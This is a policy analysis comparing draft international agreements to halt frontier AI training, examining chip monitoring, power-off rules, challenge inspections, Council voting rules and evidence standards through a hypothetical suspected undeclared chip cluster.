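States could enforce this fairly well today. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists several bottlenecks besides the factories. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. A secret factory for frontier AI chips is currently infeasible because it would be too large and complex. That would change if developers learned to train dangerous models on simpler chips. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore recommends also tracking manufacturing equipment, which both drafts would do.

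A state could also accumulate a large stock of chips under full monitoring and then break the agreement openly. On the assumptions used for B's site, 100,000 H100-equivalents would complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days, and a million would complete it in about 12. Good monitoring would give warning of the breakout but would not slow it, so the MIRI agreement lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production to what members need to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. But the Council does not have to set a limit, and either founding member could block one.

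### Silence as approval

The book draft is more permissive about reported training runs. Under its rules, a developer who plans a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP reports it to the agency in advance, and the run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days.

The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, though the member state can appeal against excessive delay. An agency with doubts about a run would presumably extend the deadline, so its silence should lead to approval only when it has overlooked a report or stopped functioning, perhaps during a budget dispute. When the agency is working normally, the rule mainly protects researchers whose reports it has overlooked.

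But if the agency did let a bad run through, it would have little time to correct the mistake, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^23 FLOP in under three hours. The agency has the power to pause a run that shows worrying capabilities, but it would have to be monitoring the run at the time.

Under the MIRI agreement, silence no longer counts as approval, and both American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing. They must check that the training code uses only approved techniques, but the article sets no deadline and does not limit their reasons for withholding approval or demanding changes. Either country could therefore hold up any medical or scientific model that needed more than 10^22 FLOP. Both drafts allow a presumption of approval for kinds of work that seem safe, but in the MIRI agreement this presumption concerns approval by the technical body, and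 the text does not make clear whether it also binds the inspectors.

The table compares the default rules in the two drafts.

| Situation | MIRI agreement | Book draft |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors cannot clear declared chips | Owner powers them off | Owner powers them off |
| Nobody responds to a report of a planned run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Training may not start | Training may start after 30 days |
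| Monitors cannot track a chip factory | AI chip production stops | AI chip production stops |
| A member wants to sell chip-making equipment to another member | Executive Council must agree by consensus | Approval depends on the risk that the buyer will divert it or withdraw |
| Members build up stocks of chips | Executive Council may limit yearly production | No rule |
| Compliance remains unverified and chips have an off-switch | Executive Council may disable them remotely | No rule |

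### Military sites, declared and undeclared

None of these rules settles the doubt about B's site. The power-off rule covers only declared facilities, but B has declared none and denies having any AI chips. The technical body cannot order B to turn off machines that may not exist, and it cannot confirm that they are off without entering the building.

One could extend the rule to whole sites and require B to cut the 14-megawatt supply until A was satisfied. But if the power runs a radar station, B would lose part of its air defence over a suspicion about AI. Few governments would sign an agreement that allowed this, and A could abuse it by raising suspicions about the military sites it most wanted shut down. Both drafts instead rely on short-notice visits for undeclared sites.

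B could bring the site under Article VII by declaring it. The article makes some allowance for military secrets, since the technical body would adapt its checks to how likely each facility is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security.

These two criteria can conflict. A military AI laboratory, for example, is very likely to have the relevant chips, which calls for closer monitoring, but it is also highly sensitive, which calls for less intrusion. Neither draft specifies which criterion should prevail. Scher and colleagues insist that monitors must still establish that such facilities are not doing dangerous work, and they worry that unequal treatment could seem unfair and weaken the agreement.

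The text does not exempt sensitive facilities from the power-off rule. If inspectors have less access, as the MIRI agreement allows, and automated tools are not yet reliable, more military clusters will fail to provide sufficient assurance, and their owners would have to turn them off. A defence ministry seems unlikely to keep them off for years. The technical body would face strong pressure to accept weaker evidence, and a government that wanted to cheat would have a strong incentive to do so at a facility it could call sensitive.

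Wiring a military cluster's chips in small groups, with slow links between the groups, may be the best compromise because inspectors could check the cables without seeing any data.

### The hardwired pause

Another approach is to replace general AI chips with chips that are little use for training. Monitors would then need to know much less about what each chip was doing. More than two dozen researchers proposed such a *hardwired pause* in a working paper in October 2026. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with *Nautilus* magazine. The plan aims for a pause of about ten years. It assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other has done so.

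In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper article that Mint published in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday describe three steps. First, states would end the production of chips that can train frontier models, including those Nvidia now sells to large data centres. They would rely on the same bottlenecks as the MIRI agreement. Shipping a single advanced lithography machine, which prints the circuits on chips, takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so a state could hardly buy one in secret.

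Manufacturers would then make *inference-only chips*, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed for training. In the strictest version, the manufacturer builds the parameters of one approved model into the circuits, and the owner cannot change them. Such chips already exist, but few customers want hardware tied to a model that will soon be out of date. A pause would make them more attractive because models would change more slowly.

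The last step is to phase out the old chips as new ones become available, so that nobody can use the old ones to restart the race. Eichengreen and his co-authors would allow some old chips to remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared and transparent research.

Eichengreen and colleagues base their case for the plan partly on how large a violation would have to be to matter. Fithian estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Eichengreen and colleagues write that an evader trying to go significantly beyond such models would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world throughout that it was using them for something else. They accept that small training runs may be impossible to detect.

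The MIRI agreement requires monitors to detect much smaller violations than the hardwired pause does. At the rate assumed for B's site, 100,000 chips running for four to six months perform between 1 × 10^27 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, over a thousand times the MIRI limit. Newer chips are faster, so the true figure for Astra is probably higher. The suspected cluster could break the MIRI limit in 1.2 days but would need at least three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so doubt about a site of this size is much less urgent under the hardwired pause. Scher and colleagues would answer that they set their limit so low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous.

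Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the margin would also shrink as training became more efficient. Suppose an evader needs 100,000 chips now, and that number falls to a third each year. The 10,000 chips at B's site would be enough in a little over two years. If a quarter of the hidden chips failed every year, the remaining chips would be enough just before the end of the third year. With the same failure rate, but with the number needed only halving each year, they would be enough in the sixth year. Progress could be slower still during a pause, but in all these examples the site would have enough chips in less than ten years.

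The plan is weakest before inference-only chips are available. These would take time to design and produce, and until then the world would depend on the chips it already has. States would have to find and register the vast majority of those existing chips and check that nobody was training on them. Fithian told Nautilus that the tools for such checks were still under development and would probably take some time to become reliable. Meanwhile, the hardwired pause would face the same doubts about declared chips as the MIRI agreement, and it would need something like the power-off rule for chips that monitors could not verify.

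Fithian expects business records to help with the search. A company that spends $10 million on computers will normally report it to the tax authorities to claim a valuable deduction. This argument is convincing for companies, but armed forces do not file tax returns, and smugglers leave fewer records. If the estimate of 100,000 to 1 million smuggled H100s in China is right, the hidden stock there may already be as large as the fleet Fithian describes, though it could be scattered among many owners. Eichengreen and colleagues themselves list an insufficient census of old chips among the reasons a pause might fail.

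Inference-only chips would also not remove the risk from existing models. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a plan can permit inference freely only because existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers created one that was, monitors would have to detect dangerous uses or confirm that chips ran only approved models. They would also have to find every small cluster able to run it. Holliday suggests that inference-only chips could be set to accept only models that had passed safety standards. But if the safety tests missed a danger in a model built into a chip's circuits, the owner could not correct the model and could only turn the chip off.

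### Destroying chips

States could go further and destroy AI chips, an option Scher and colleagues considered but decided against. The main benefit would be a longer breakout time, the time between a decision to break the agreement and the dangerous result. A country without AI chips or the means to make them might need a decade or more to rebuild, and other countries would probably notice. A country that still had chips might move quickly, leaving others little time to respond.

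Their main objection is that the world would lose the benefits of existing AI models, which they regard as safe to keep using. States would also lose a reason to join the agreement, since continued access to chips is a benefit that non-members would not have. Because they think monitors can track chips and check their use, they do not consider the extra breakout time clearly worth these losses. They would reconsider allowing chip production if monitoring it proved infeasible, and they mention a complete ban on new AI chips as an alternative.

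This reasoning depends on effective monitoring. Owners have to keep chips switched off when monitors fail to clear them, so the more often this happens, the less benefit the chips provide. Destroying chips would also remove the need to tell training from inference, since any working AI cluster would be a violation. But nobody can undo the destruction after a false alarm, so it is a poor response to doubt about a single facility. It makes more sense as a general policy that states agree on in advance.

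Chips left idle under an agreement could also make AI advance very fast if the agreement ends, according to a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the paper's own model of a single laboratory, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the laboratory partly catches up later. Even so, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the accumulated risk during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards. A pause that begins after about 13 months increases the total risk, because by then the laboratory is holding a more dangerous AI model. These results assume that the risk of each advance grows in proportion to its speed. If it grows faster than that, rapid catching up could cancel the benefit of pausing, and the case for destroying chips or limiting their production would be stronger.

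Destroying chips would not remove the doubt about B's site either. If B had hidden 10,000 chips there while other states destroyed theirs, it would own one of the largest AI clusters left.

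## Clarification requests and challenge inspections

The power-off rule does not apply to the suspected site, so state A has to ask state B for an explanation and, if the answer is unconvincing, seek a visit. Articles X and XI of the MIRI agreement and the book draft set out this procedure. The two drafts have almost the same wording and the same deadlines, which they adapt from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. That treaty has been in force since 1997, so there is a long record of how states use such a procedure.

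### From a concern to a visit

A first notifies B of its concern and shares it with the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. A does not need proof, because Article XI covers "ambiguous situations" as well as possible breaches. B has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and 5 days to provide clarification, compared with 10 days under the chemical weapons treaty. Scher and colleagues chose 5 days because digital work moves quickly, and they think even that may be too long.

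Neither AI draft defines what counts as a clarification. The chemical weapons treaty requires the reply to contain enough information to answer the doubt and to explain how that information resolves it. Under the AI drafts, B could arguably meet the deadline with one sentence denying that it does any AI work. A list of the equipment that uses the 14 megawatts would help A far more, but B may want to keep that information secret.

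If the reply does not satisfy A, A can take the matter to the Council. The Council shares the relevant information it holds, and it may ask the technical body to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. A can also request a challenge inspection. The visit needs the Council's approval, which must be unanimous in the MIRI agreement and by a majority in the book draft. Neither text gives the Council a deadline.

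Once the Council calls for an inspection, B must grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials from other member states may watch the site and search any people or vehicles that leave. Ten thousand H100s would fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each, which B could hardly remove unnoticed. But within a day B could erase its training records, send a finished model out over a cable, and replace the fast connections between chips with slow ones. Watching the exits therefore preserves evidence that B has undeclared chips better than it preserves evidence of what B did with them.

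The watch also depends on having officials nearby. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). B never declared its site, so nobody would be stationed outside it, and A would have to get people to the gate within hours.

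Going through Article XI first also gives B at least five days' warning before anyone may search a truck. Satellites could record heavy traffic during those days, and both drafts forbid B from deliberately hiding the site from them. Article X appears to let A skip the exchange and request an inspection at once if it has "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The chemical weapons treaty explicitly lets its members request an inspection at any time, though they should try to clarify a doubt first whenever possible. A government loses little by asking first if it suspects a misunderstanding, but it has good reason to request an inspection immediately if it suspects deliberate deception.

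The state requesting an inspection and the state being inspected must both approve the inspectors. To save time, the technical body is supposed to work with member states on lists of approved people. Neither draft has a rule for what happens if the inspected state rejects every candidate who knows enough about AI hardware. The Council can also propose an inspection based on the technical body's own analysis, without a request from any state. The approval rule has a gap in that case because there is no requesting state to approve the inspectors.

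The lists of inspectors may be short because the job pays much less than frontier AI work. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If few qualified people want the job, each inspector B rejects leaves the team noticeably weaker.

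The two drafts differ on who the inspectors work for. In the book draft, they work for the new international agency. The MIRI agreement requires only that both sides approve them, so they could be officials of A or another government. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that multilateral agreements use inspectors from an institution 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for bilateral ones. They argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, because B could easily blame an unfavourable reading of it on the inspectors' loyalties.

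Inspectors must protect B's secrets and tell the Council only what is relevant to the agreement. Under the MIRI agreement, however, the technical body must pass everything it receives, including inspection results, to the United States and China without filtering. If B is a third country, it has to assume that anything in the inspectors' report will reach both powers' intelligence services. That gives even an innocent B a reason to limit what the inspectors see.

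### When the visit settles nothing

The procedure in both drafts ends with the visit and has no rule for a refusal or an unclear result. A could ask the Council to rule that B has broken the agreement, or request another visit and wait for approval again.

B is more likely to offer partial access. It might open most of the site but close one hall, or forbid the inspectors to bring instruments. Both drafts require "access to a suspected site" but don't specify how much. The Chemical Weapons Convention has fuller rules for this case. An inspected state may protect sensitive installations, but it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. If it offers less than full access, it must try to agree with the inspectors on another way to establish the facts.

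That treaty also requires the inspectors' final report to assess how much access and cooperation they received. This would help A judge how much a clean result should lower its suspicion. Under the AI drafts, inspectors could include this information but don't have to.

Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state whose doubts remain 60 days after it asked the Council for clarification may request a special session of all member states, which can recommend measures. The session need not resolve the doubt, but it keeps the case open and brings it to a wider group. An AI agreement could copy this step, but it would need a much shorter wait, because in 60 days a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete about twenty training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

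The existing text provides a sensible outcome for one kind of unclear result. If inspectors find AI chips but cannot tell what B used them for, B would have to declare the site or move the chips to one it had already declared. If monitors then could not clear the chips, the power-off rule would apply. The text does not spell out this sequence, but it follows from the articles on declaration and chip use. There is no such fallback when inspectors cannot tell whether there are any chips.

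Inspections may be inconclusive more often for AI than for chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a chemical inspector can often check whether a substance is present, while an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, but the same researchers expect AI inspection methods to need continuous revision because AI capabilities change over cycles of 6 to 24 months.

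The table compares the drafts with their model and with the 2023 compute-cap treaty.

| Step | MIRI agreement and book draft | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX | 2023 compute-cap treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a concern | Acknowledge in 36 hours, clarify in 5 days | Clarify in 10 days | Consultation, no deadline |
| Visit to a suspected site | If the Council approves | Unless the Council blocks it | Protocol still to be negotiated |
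| Warning before the visit | Access within 24 hours of the Council's call | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the point of entry | None set |
| Choice of inspectors | Both sides approve them | The organisation's head designates them | Not settled |
| Yearly limit | 20 in any one country | None | Not settled |
| Must the report assess the access given? | No | Yes | Not settled |
| Doubt remains afterwards | No rule | Special session of members after 60 days | No rule |

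The chemical weapons treaty also protects B. After the visit, the treaty's Council considers whether the accusing state abused its right to an inspection, and may examine whether that state should bear some of the cost. The AI drafts require credible information and limit the number of visits, but they set no penalty for a baseless request. A could use an inspection to look at B's radar, and the worst consequence would be a refusal of its next request.

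### Inspections in the other plans

Under Miotti's draft treaty, A and B would consult each other and settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. Member states would also agree to negotiate a protocol letting independent evaluators investigate within their borders, but A would have no right to a visit until that protocol was finished.

The treaty provides a hotline between national leaders. Each state must also develop and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the cap. Such a plan could be fast and effective against a company operating in B's territory. But if B's own government runs the suspected site, the plan doesn't help A, because B would have to use it against itself.

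Two other proposals include inspections as one tool among several. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, lists routine and challenge inspections among the verification methods. It suggests an international institution could carry them out, partly to reduce suspicion between states. The campaign group PauseAI lists inspections of data centres, AI developers and chip factories. Of the three drafts in the opening table, only the MIRI agreement and the book draft have timetables to compare with the speed of a violation.

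### How fast a violation could finish

The length of a training run depends on the number of chips and on *utilisation*, the share of their peak speed that the run achieves. In seconds,

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × 990 × 10^12 × utilisation)

At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about three days for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The earlier figure of 1.2 days assumed a faster 8-bit number format and 50 percent utilisation. The slower rate favours the inspection procedure by giving inspectors more time. The second run in the table, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, matches the largest published compute estimate for any model as of September 2025.

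| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI limit) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 146 days |

If B uses all the time allowed, clarification and access take six days, even if the Council approves the inspection immediately. In that time the suspected cluster could finish two banned runs. If A skipped clarification and the Council again approved the inspection immediately, B would still have 24 hours, enough for about a third of a run. These estimates assume that B started training when A complained, but B could have finished weeks before a satellite passed overhead.

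Inspectors could catch a run of 10^24 FLOP in progress if B used only 1,000 chips, since it would last 29 days, but a cluster of that size is much harder to find from outside. The limit is difficult to enforce by inspection at any scale, because a larger, more visible cluster would finish the run too quickly.

A frontier-scale run would leave time for an inspection. A cluster of 100,000 H100s passes the MIRI limit after seven hours. After six days it has used about twenty times the limit, but has completed only 4 percent of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If A noticed the cluster halfway through the run, 73 days would remain, so the Council could deliberate for two months and inspectors would still arrive before the end. The cluster would also be easier to detect, because it draws about 140 megawatts, including cooling.

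How much a missed breach matters depends on the limit's purpose. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to leave a buffer against better training methods, so one undetected training run slightly above it would use up some of that buffer without causing a catastrophe. The procedure could therefore still serve its main purpose if it reliably interrupted much larger runs.

The buffer would shrink as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, 100,000 chips could match the result of the 146-day run in 49 days after one year, 16 days after two years and a little over 5 days after three. By then a violator could finish within the six-day sequence. A successful ban on research would delay this.

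An inspection also does not stop a training run, and neither draft gives the Council a specific power to switch off machines at an undeclared site while inspectors wait outside. Both drafts require a state that discovers a banned run to halt it, which works against a rogue company but not against a secret government project. B could also save a copy of its partly trained model and continue on other chips, but it would need another cluster, and spare clusters of 100,000 chips are hard to hide.

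Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines of hours and days are short enough for states to wait for a ruling before acting on their own. The untimed stage makes states less likely to wait, because B can answer on the fifth day and the Council can then ask for documents and technical sessions with no time limit. A government that believes a dangerous run is under way may be unwilling to wait for a process with no end date.

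### Twenty inspections a year

Both drafts allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, although the Council can change the number. All the other members share this quota, so if they have already requested 15 inspections of a country, only five remain among them for that year. The quota is the same for a country with thousands of computing sites as for one with a handful. Neither draft specifies whether a second visit to the same site counts separately.

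In the Bayes example, 170 of 1,000 sites had a suspicious power signal. If all of them were in B, inspectors making 20 visits a year would need eight and a half years to visit each one once. If they chose sites at random, a site with a hidden cluster would have about a 12 percent chance of a visit in the first year. Visits in that example expose 60 percent of real clusters, so the chance of exposure would be about 7 percent. But A would not choose at random, and a closed military site that draws 14 megawatts would probably be near the top of its list.

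The quota would be most restrictive soon after an agreement took effect. Both drafts allow challenge inspections during the 120 days when states declare their clusters. Monitors would have the most doubts then, because they would not yet have a reliable register to check their observations against.

A limit on the number of inspections protects the inspected country from repeated visits to its military sites. The same concern lay behind the 1963 dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three inspections a year or seven, because inspectors sent to investigate a tremor could also have spied. War on the Rocks notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a comprehensive ban.

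The United States and the Soviet Union dropped underground tests from the 1963 treaty instead of agreeing on how much doubt to tolerate, so they never had to deal with an inconclusive inspection. The quota of 20 inspections in the AI drafts has no more scientific basis than the numbers proposed in 1963, and Scher and colleagues call the figures in their text best guesses. The quota is higher than either side's figure in 1963, but it may still be too low if there are far more suspicious buildings than there were suspicious tremors.

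In 1974 the two governments partly solved this problem by agreeing to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons. States could similarly cap AI training runs at a size above which inspectors would have time to catch a violation. On 100,000 chips, a run must exceed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to last longer than the six-day sequence. A limit at that level would be easier to enforce by inspection than one of 10^24 FLOP, but it would permit runs twenty times larger than the MIRI drafters consider prudent.

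### What states have done with the right to inspect

By 2021, 24 years after the chemical weapons treaty took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society. Those were routine visits, in which inspectors check what a state has declared and the state cooperates. The OPCW's news archive also lists a practice challenge inspection in the United States in August 2001.

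States have suspected violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention without requesting a challenge inspection. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, a US-led coalition bombed several sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. An inspection could have tested the suspicion about that site before the coalition destroyed it.

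The Council's power to block requests does not explain very well why no state has requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The AI drafts require approval first, so inspections under them would be harder to obtain.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states do not request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as a patron. The treaty's text suggests further reasons. An accuser must submit the information behind its suspicion, which could expose its intelligence sources, and it may face consequences if its request is judged abusive. It may also fear an inconclusive inspection, because the accused state could present the result as proof of innocence. The right to request inspections may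 still deter some violations even when unused, but how many is hard to measure.

The chemical weapons record therefore offers no example of a challenge inspection that ended in doubt, but it does include a requested visit that never took place. After the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent, Russia asked OPCW inspectors to investigate. TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons* reports that the organisation's head, Fernando Arias, said the visit had not taken place because Russia set stricter conditions than other countries had. Russia could claim that it had invited the inspectors, even though they learned nothing on the ground.

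B could use the same tactic by disputing names, instruments or halls until the training run ended. The 24-hour deadline in the AI drafts is meant to prevent this, but it would work only if somebody had the authority to rule B's conditions unacceptable. A fuller definition of access would help, as would a rule that treated conditions still unresolved at the deadline as a refusal.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers to get around states' reluctance to accuse one another. A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with any information operators volunteered. An anomaly in the use of computing power would set off a challenge inspection without any state having to request one. This could spare a small country from accusing a powerful neighbour. The inspected state would also find it easier to accept a visit, because it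 could treat the visit as a technical matter.

The trigger would need careful calibration. If the power signal in the Bayes example set off a visit every time, inspectors would go to 170 sites, 90 of them innocent, and use up the quota many times over. A stricter trigger would spare more innocent sites but miss more clusters. Any trigger based on the power signal would also work poorly at sites with their own generators and no connection to the monitoring network, which a government planning a secret project would presumably prefer.

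An automatic trigger for inspections would not guarantee that inspectors get access. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea after it received intelligence about undeclared plutonium production. Automatic triggers are meant to remove the need for a rival government to demand an inspection, and in this case the agency made the demand itself. North Korea refused, and soon announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its refusal was a much clearer breach than anything the agency could prove about the plutonium, but the agency still did not know how much North Korea had made.

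## Who decides whether a violation has occurred

Inspectors can report what they saw, or that a state turned them away, but in the MIRI agreement and the book draft, the Executive Council decides whether this amounts to a violation. The Council also decides beforehand whether inspectors may visit a suspected site, and afterwards which penalties to recommend. If state B is a member of the Council, it can vote on its own case in all three decisions, because neither draft requires an accused member to abstain.

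### Consensus between two powers

In the MIRI agreement, the Council's "proactive" decisions need consensus between its two initial members, the United States and China. Suppose these are states A and B, in either order. B can block an inspection of its 14-megawatt site. If a defector then brings A the training records, B can block a finding that it broke the agreement. The Council can take away hardware or call for sanctions only after it finds a violation, so B's vote blocks those penalties too.

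The draft doesn't define "proactive". A lawyer could argue that the word excludes rulings on past breaches, but then the draft would have no voting rule for them. MIRI's summary describes the Council as acting by "unanimous consensus" and mentions no exception.

The veto also protects the accuser. If A attacked the site, the Council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, but A could block a ruling against itself. The Council therefore cannot rule against either founder without that founder's consent, whether the charge is cheating or attacking a country that had complied.

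Other members have no vote, though the Council may invite selected members to its debates and show them sensitive information. If B is a third country, the Council can act against it when both founders agree, but not if one of them protects B. If A is a third country that suspects a founder, it can raise its concern but needs that founder's permission to inspect. MIRI's summary suggests that the Council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. That is plausible for a dispute between two countries that neither founder needs to protect, but not when a founder is accused.

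### A majority of fifteen

The treaty draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* spreads the decision more widely. Five of the Council's 15 seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom). The treaty's members elect the other ten for two-year terms. Each state on the Council has one vote and none has a veto. A majority can approve an inspection or find a violation. If all 15 vote, B needs seven allies to defeat a proposal.

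B could get the same result with fewer allies by boycotting the meeting. The Council needs two-thirds of its 15 members, or ten states, to hold a valid vote. If B and five allies stay away, leaving nine, the Council cannot decide anything. A short clause allowing votes on inspections without a quorum could close this gap. The draft also doesn't specify whether a majority means eight of all 15 members or a majority of those present, which could be as few as six.

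A larger Council should also judge evidence better, as long as its members think independently. Suppose that each state has a 70 percent chance of voting correctly on whether an inspection is justified. Two states that must agree will approve a justified inspection 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). For a majority of 15, the probability is

P = Σ C(15, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(15 − k), summed from k = 8 to 15, ≈ 0.95

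where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k states out of 15. The larger Council would also approve fewer unjustified inspections, 5 percent instead of 9 percent. If the accused is a member and always votes no, the chance of approving a justified inspection falls from 95 to 91 percent in the larger Council, and from 49 percent to zero in the smaller one.

Real votes would be less independent than this. If the 15 states formed three equal blocs that each voted as one, the Council would judge no better than three voters, and its accuracy would fall from 95 percent to 78 percent. States that all rely on one government's satellite pictures would also tend to make the same mistakes.

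Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Council vote against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Blocking an inspection takes 31 of 41 votes, so inspectors go in if the members are divided or undecided.

If the MIRI agreement used the same rule, neither the United States nor China could vote in a dispute between them, so nobody could stop the inspection. Each country could in effect inspect the other up to the yearly quota of 20 visits. This is fairly close to START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, under which inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. However, those visits were mainly to sites that the two sides had listed in advance, so a right to enter any suspected building would demand more of both governments.

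| Can an accused Council member block the decision alone? | MIRI agreement | Book draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of a suspected site | Yes | No, but six absent members can | No, and it has no vote |
| Ruling that it broke the agreement | Yes | No, but six absent members can | No, two-thirds of the Council decide |
| Official call for penalties | Yes | No, but six absent members can | No |

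The 2023 compute-cap treaty has no council of its own and relies on the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action against itself or an ally.

### The case for letting the two powers judge for themselves

Scher and colleagues would probably accept most of this description but deny that it is a flaw. They write that decision-making power in their draft reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". No agreement can work without both the United States and China, and powerful states will join only if membership serves their security. A Council in which other countries could outvote the United States and China would be useless if it kept either of them out, even though it might look fairer. A small Council can also change the rules faster as technology develops.

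The two founders also don't depend on the Council to establish the facts. Each would run its own verification, combining its intelligence services' findings with the technical body's unfiltered data. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher explains that countries will want to check for themselves whether others are complying. The design is meant to give both founders this assurance while limiting their autonomy as little as possible.

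Their last argument is that no text can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. The MIRI agreement allows a member with credible evidence to take Protective Action without a prior ruling, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. A can therefore reach its own verdict and act on it even if B vetoes an official one.

This is a realistic account of how great powers behave. It works reasonably well for declared chips, where both governments would see the same registers and test results, but badly for the suspected site. If B vetoes the inspection, the technical body has no results to pass on, and A has only the satellite pictures it already had.

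The veto would still be some evidence of a violation. In the earlier example, 80 violating sites and 90 innocent ones showed a suspicious power signal. If governments vetoed inspections at 90 percent of the violating sites and at the half of the innocent ones where they had military secrets to protect, there would be 72 vetoes at violating sites and 45 at innocent ones. A veto would therefore raise A's suspicion from 47 to 62 percent, but A still wouldn't have seen what was in the building.

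Even if two governments shared all their data, they might reach different conclusions because they started with different suspicions. Such a disagreement can lead governments to abandon a treaty. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia later announced that it would no longer abide by it.

The Council would then reach collective judgements mainly in cases against third countries, and only when Washington and Beijing agreed. In disputes between the two, they could use the Council to exchange evidence and explanations, and a private explanation could clear up some false alarms before anyone acted. But each government would still reach its own verdict, and the other members would have to choose between the two without a right to see the data behind either.

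The book draft gives ordinary members slightly more information. If its agency determines that a declared training run broke the treaty, it must send all members enough information to judge for themselves. Otherwise, it keeps information about declared runs confidential. Members could therefore check a finding that a run broke the treaty but not a finding that it complied, so they would be poorly placed to notice a violation the agency missed.

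One compromise would be to remove the veto over inspections but keep it over penalties. Similarly, the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. The United States and China could agree in advance that inspections within the quota need no vote. Each would accept more intrusion than under the current text, but neither would gain new power to punish the other. This seems the most useful change to the MIRI agreement's voting rules, since independent verification cannot supply the facts about B's site.

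### How much proof is enough

Voting rules specify who must be persuaded, but not how strong the evidence must be. Both drafts require "credible information" for a challenge inspection and "credible evidence" for Protective Action, the category that includes military force. "Evidence" sounds more demanding than "information", but neither draft defines the difference or attaches a probability to either phrase. The Council rules on whether there was a violation between these two steps, and the drafts require only that it "determines" there was one.

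"Credible" better describes the quality of a report than the likelihood that A's inference from it is correct. The power reading at B's site could be credible even though more than half of such readings come from sites where no violation occurred, and it would remain credible after inspectors visited and found nothing. A could cite the same reading whether its suspicion was 47, 26 or 8 percent, and B would have little basis in the text for objecting.

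The standard could vary with the response, using the earlier formula for shutting down chips. C is now the harm from acting against an innocent state, and L is the loss from ignoring a guilty one. Suppose L is 100 units, and an inspection does an innocent state 1 unit of harm, sanctions 25 and an attack 300. The probability of a violation needed to justify each response, C/(C + L), is then about 1 percent for the inspection, 20 percent for sanctions and 75 percent for the attack. B's site would qualify for an inspection after the power signal. If the weaker kind of inspection found nothing, the remaining 26 percent chance of a violation would still justify sanctions, but the 8 percent chance remaining after the better kind would not.

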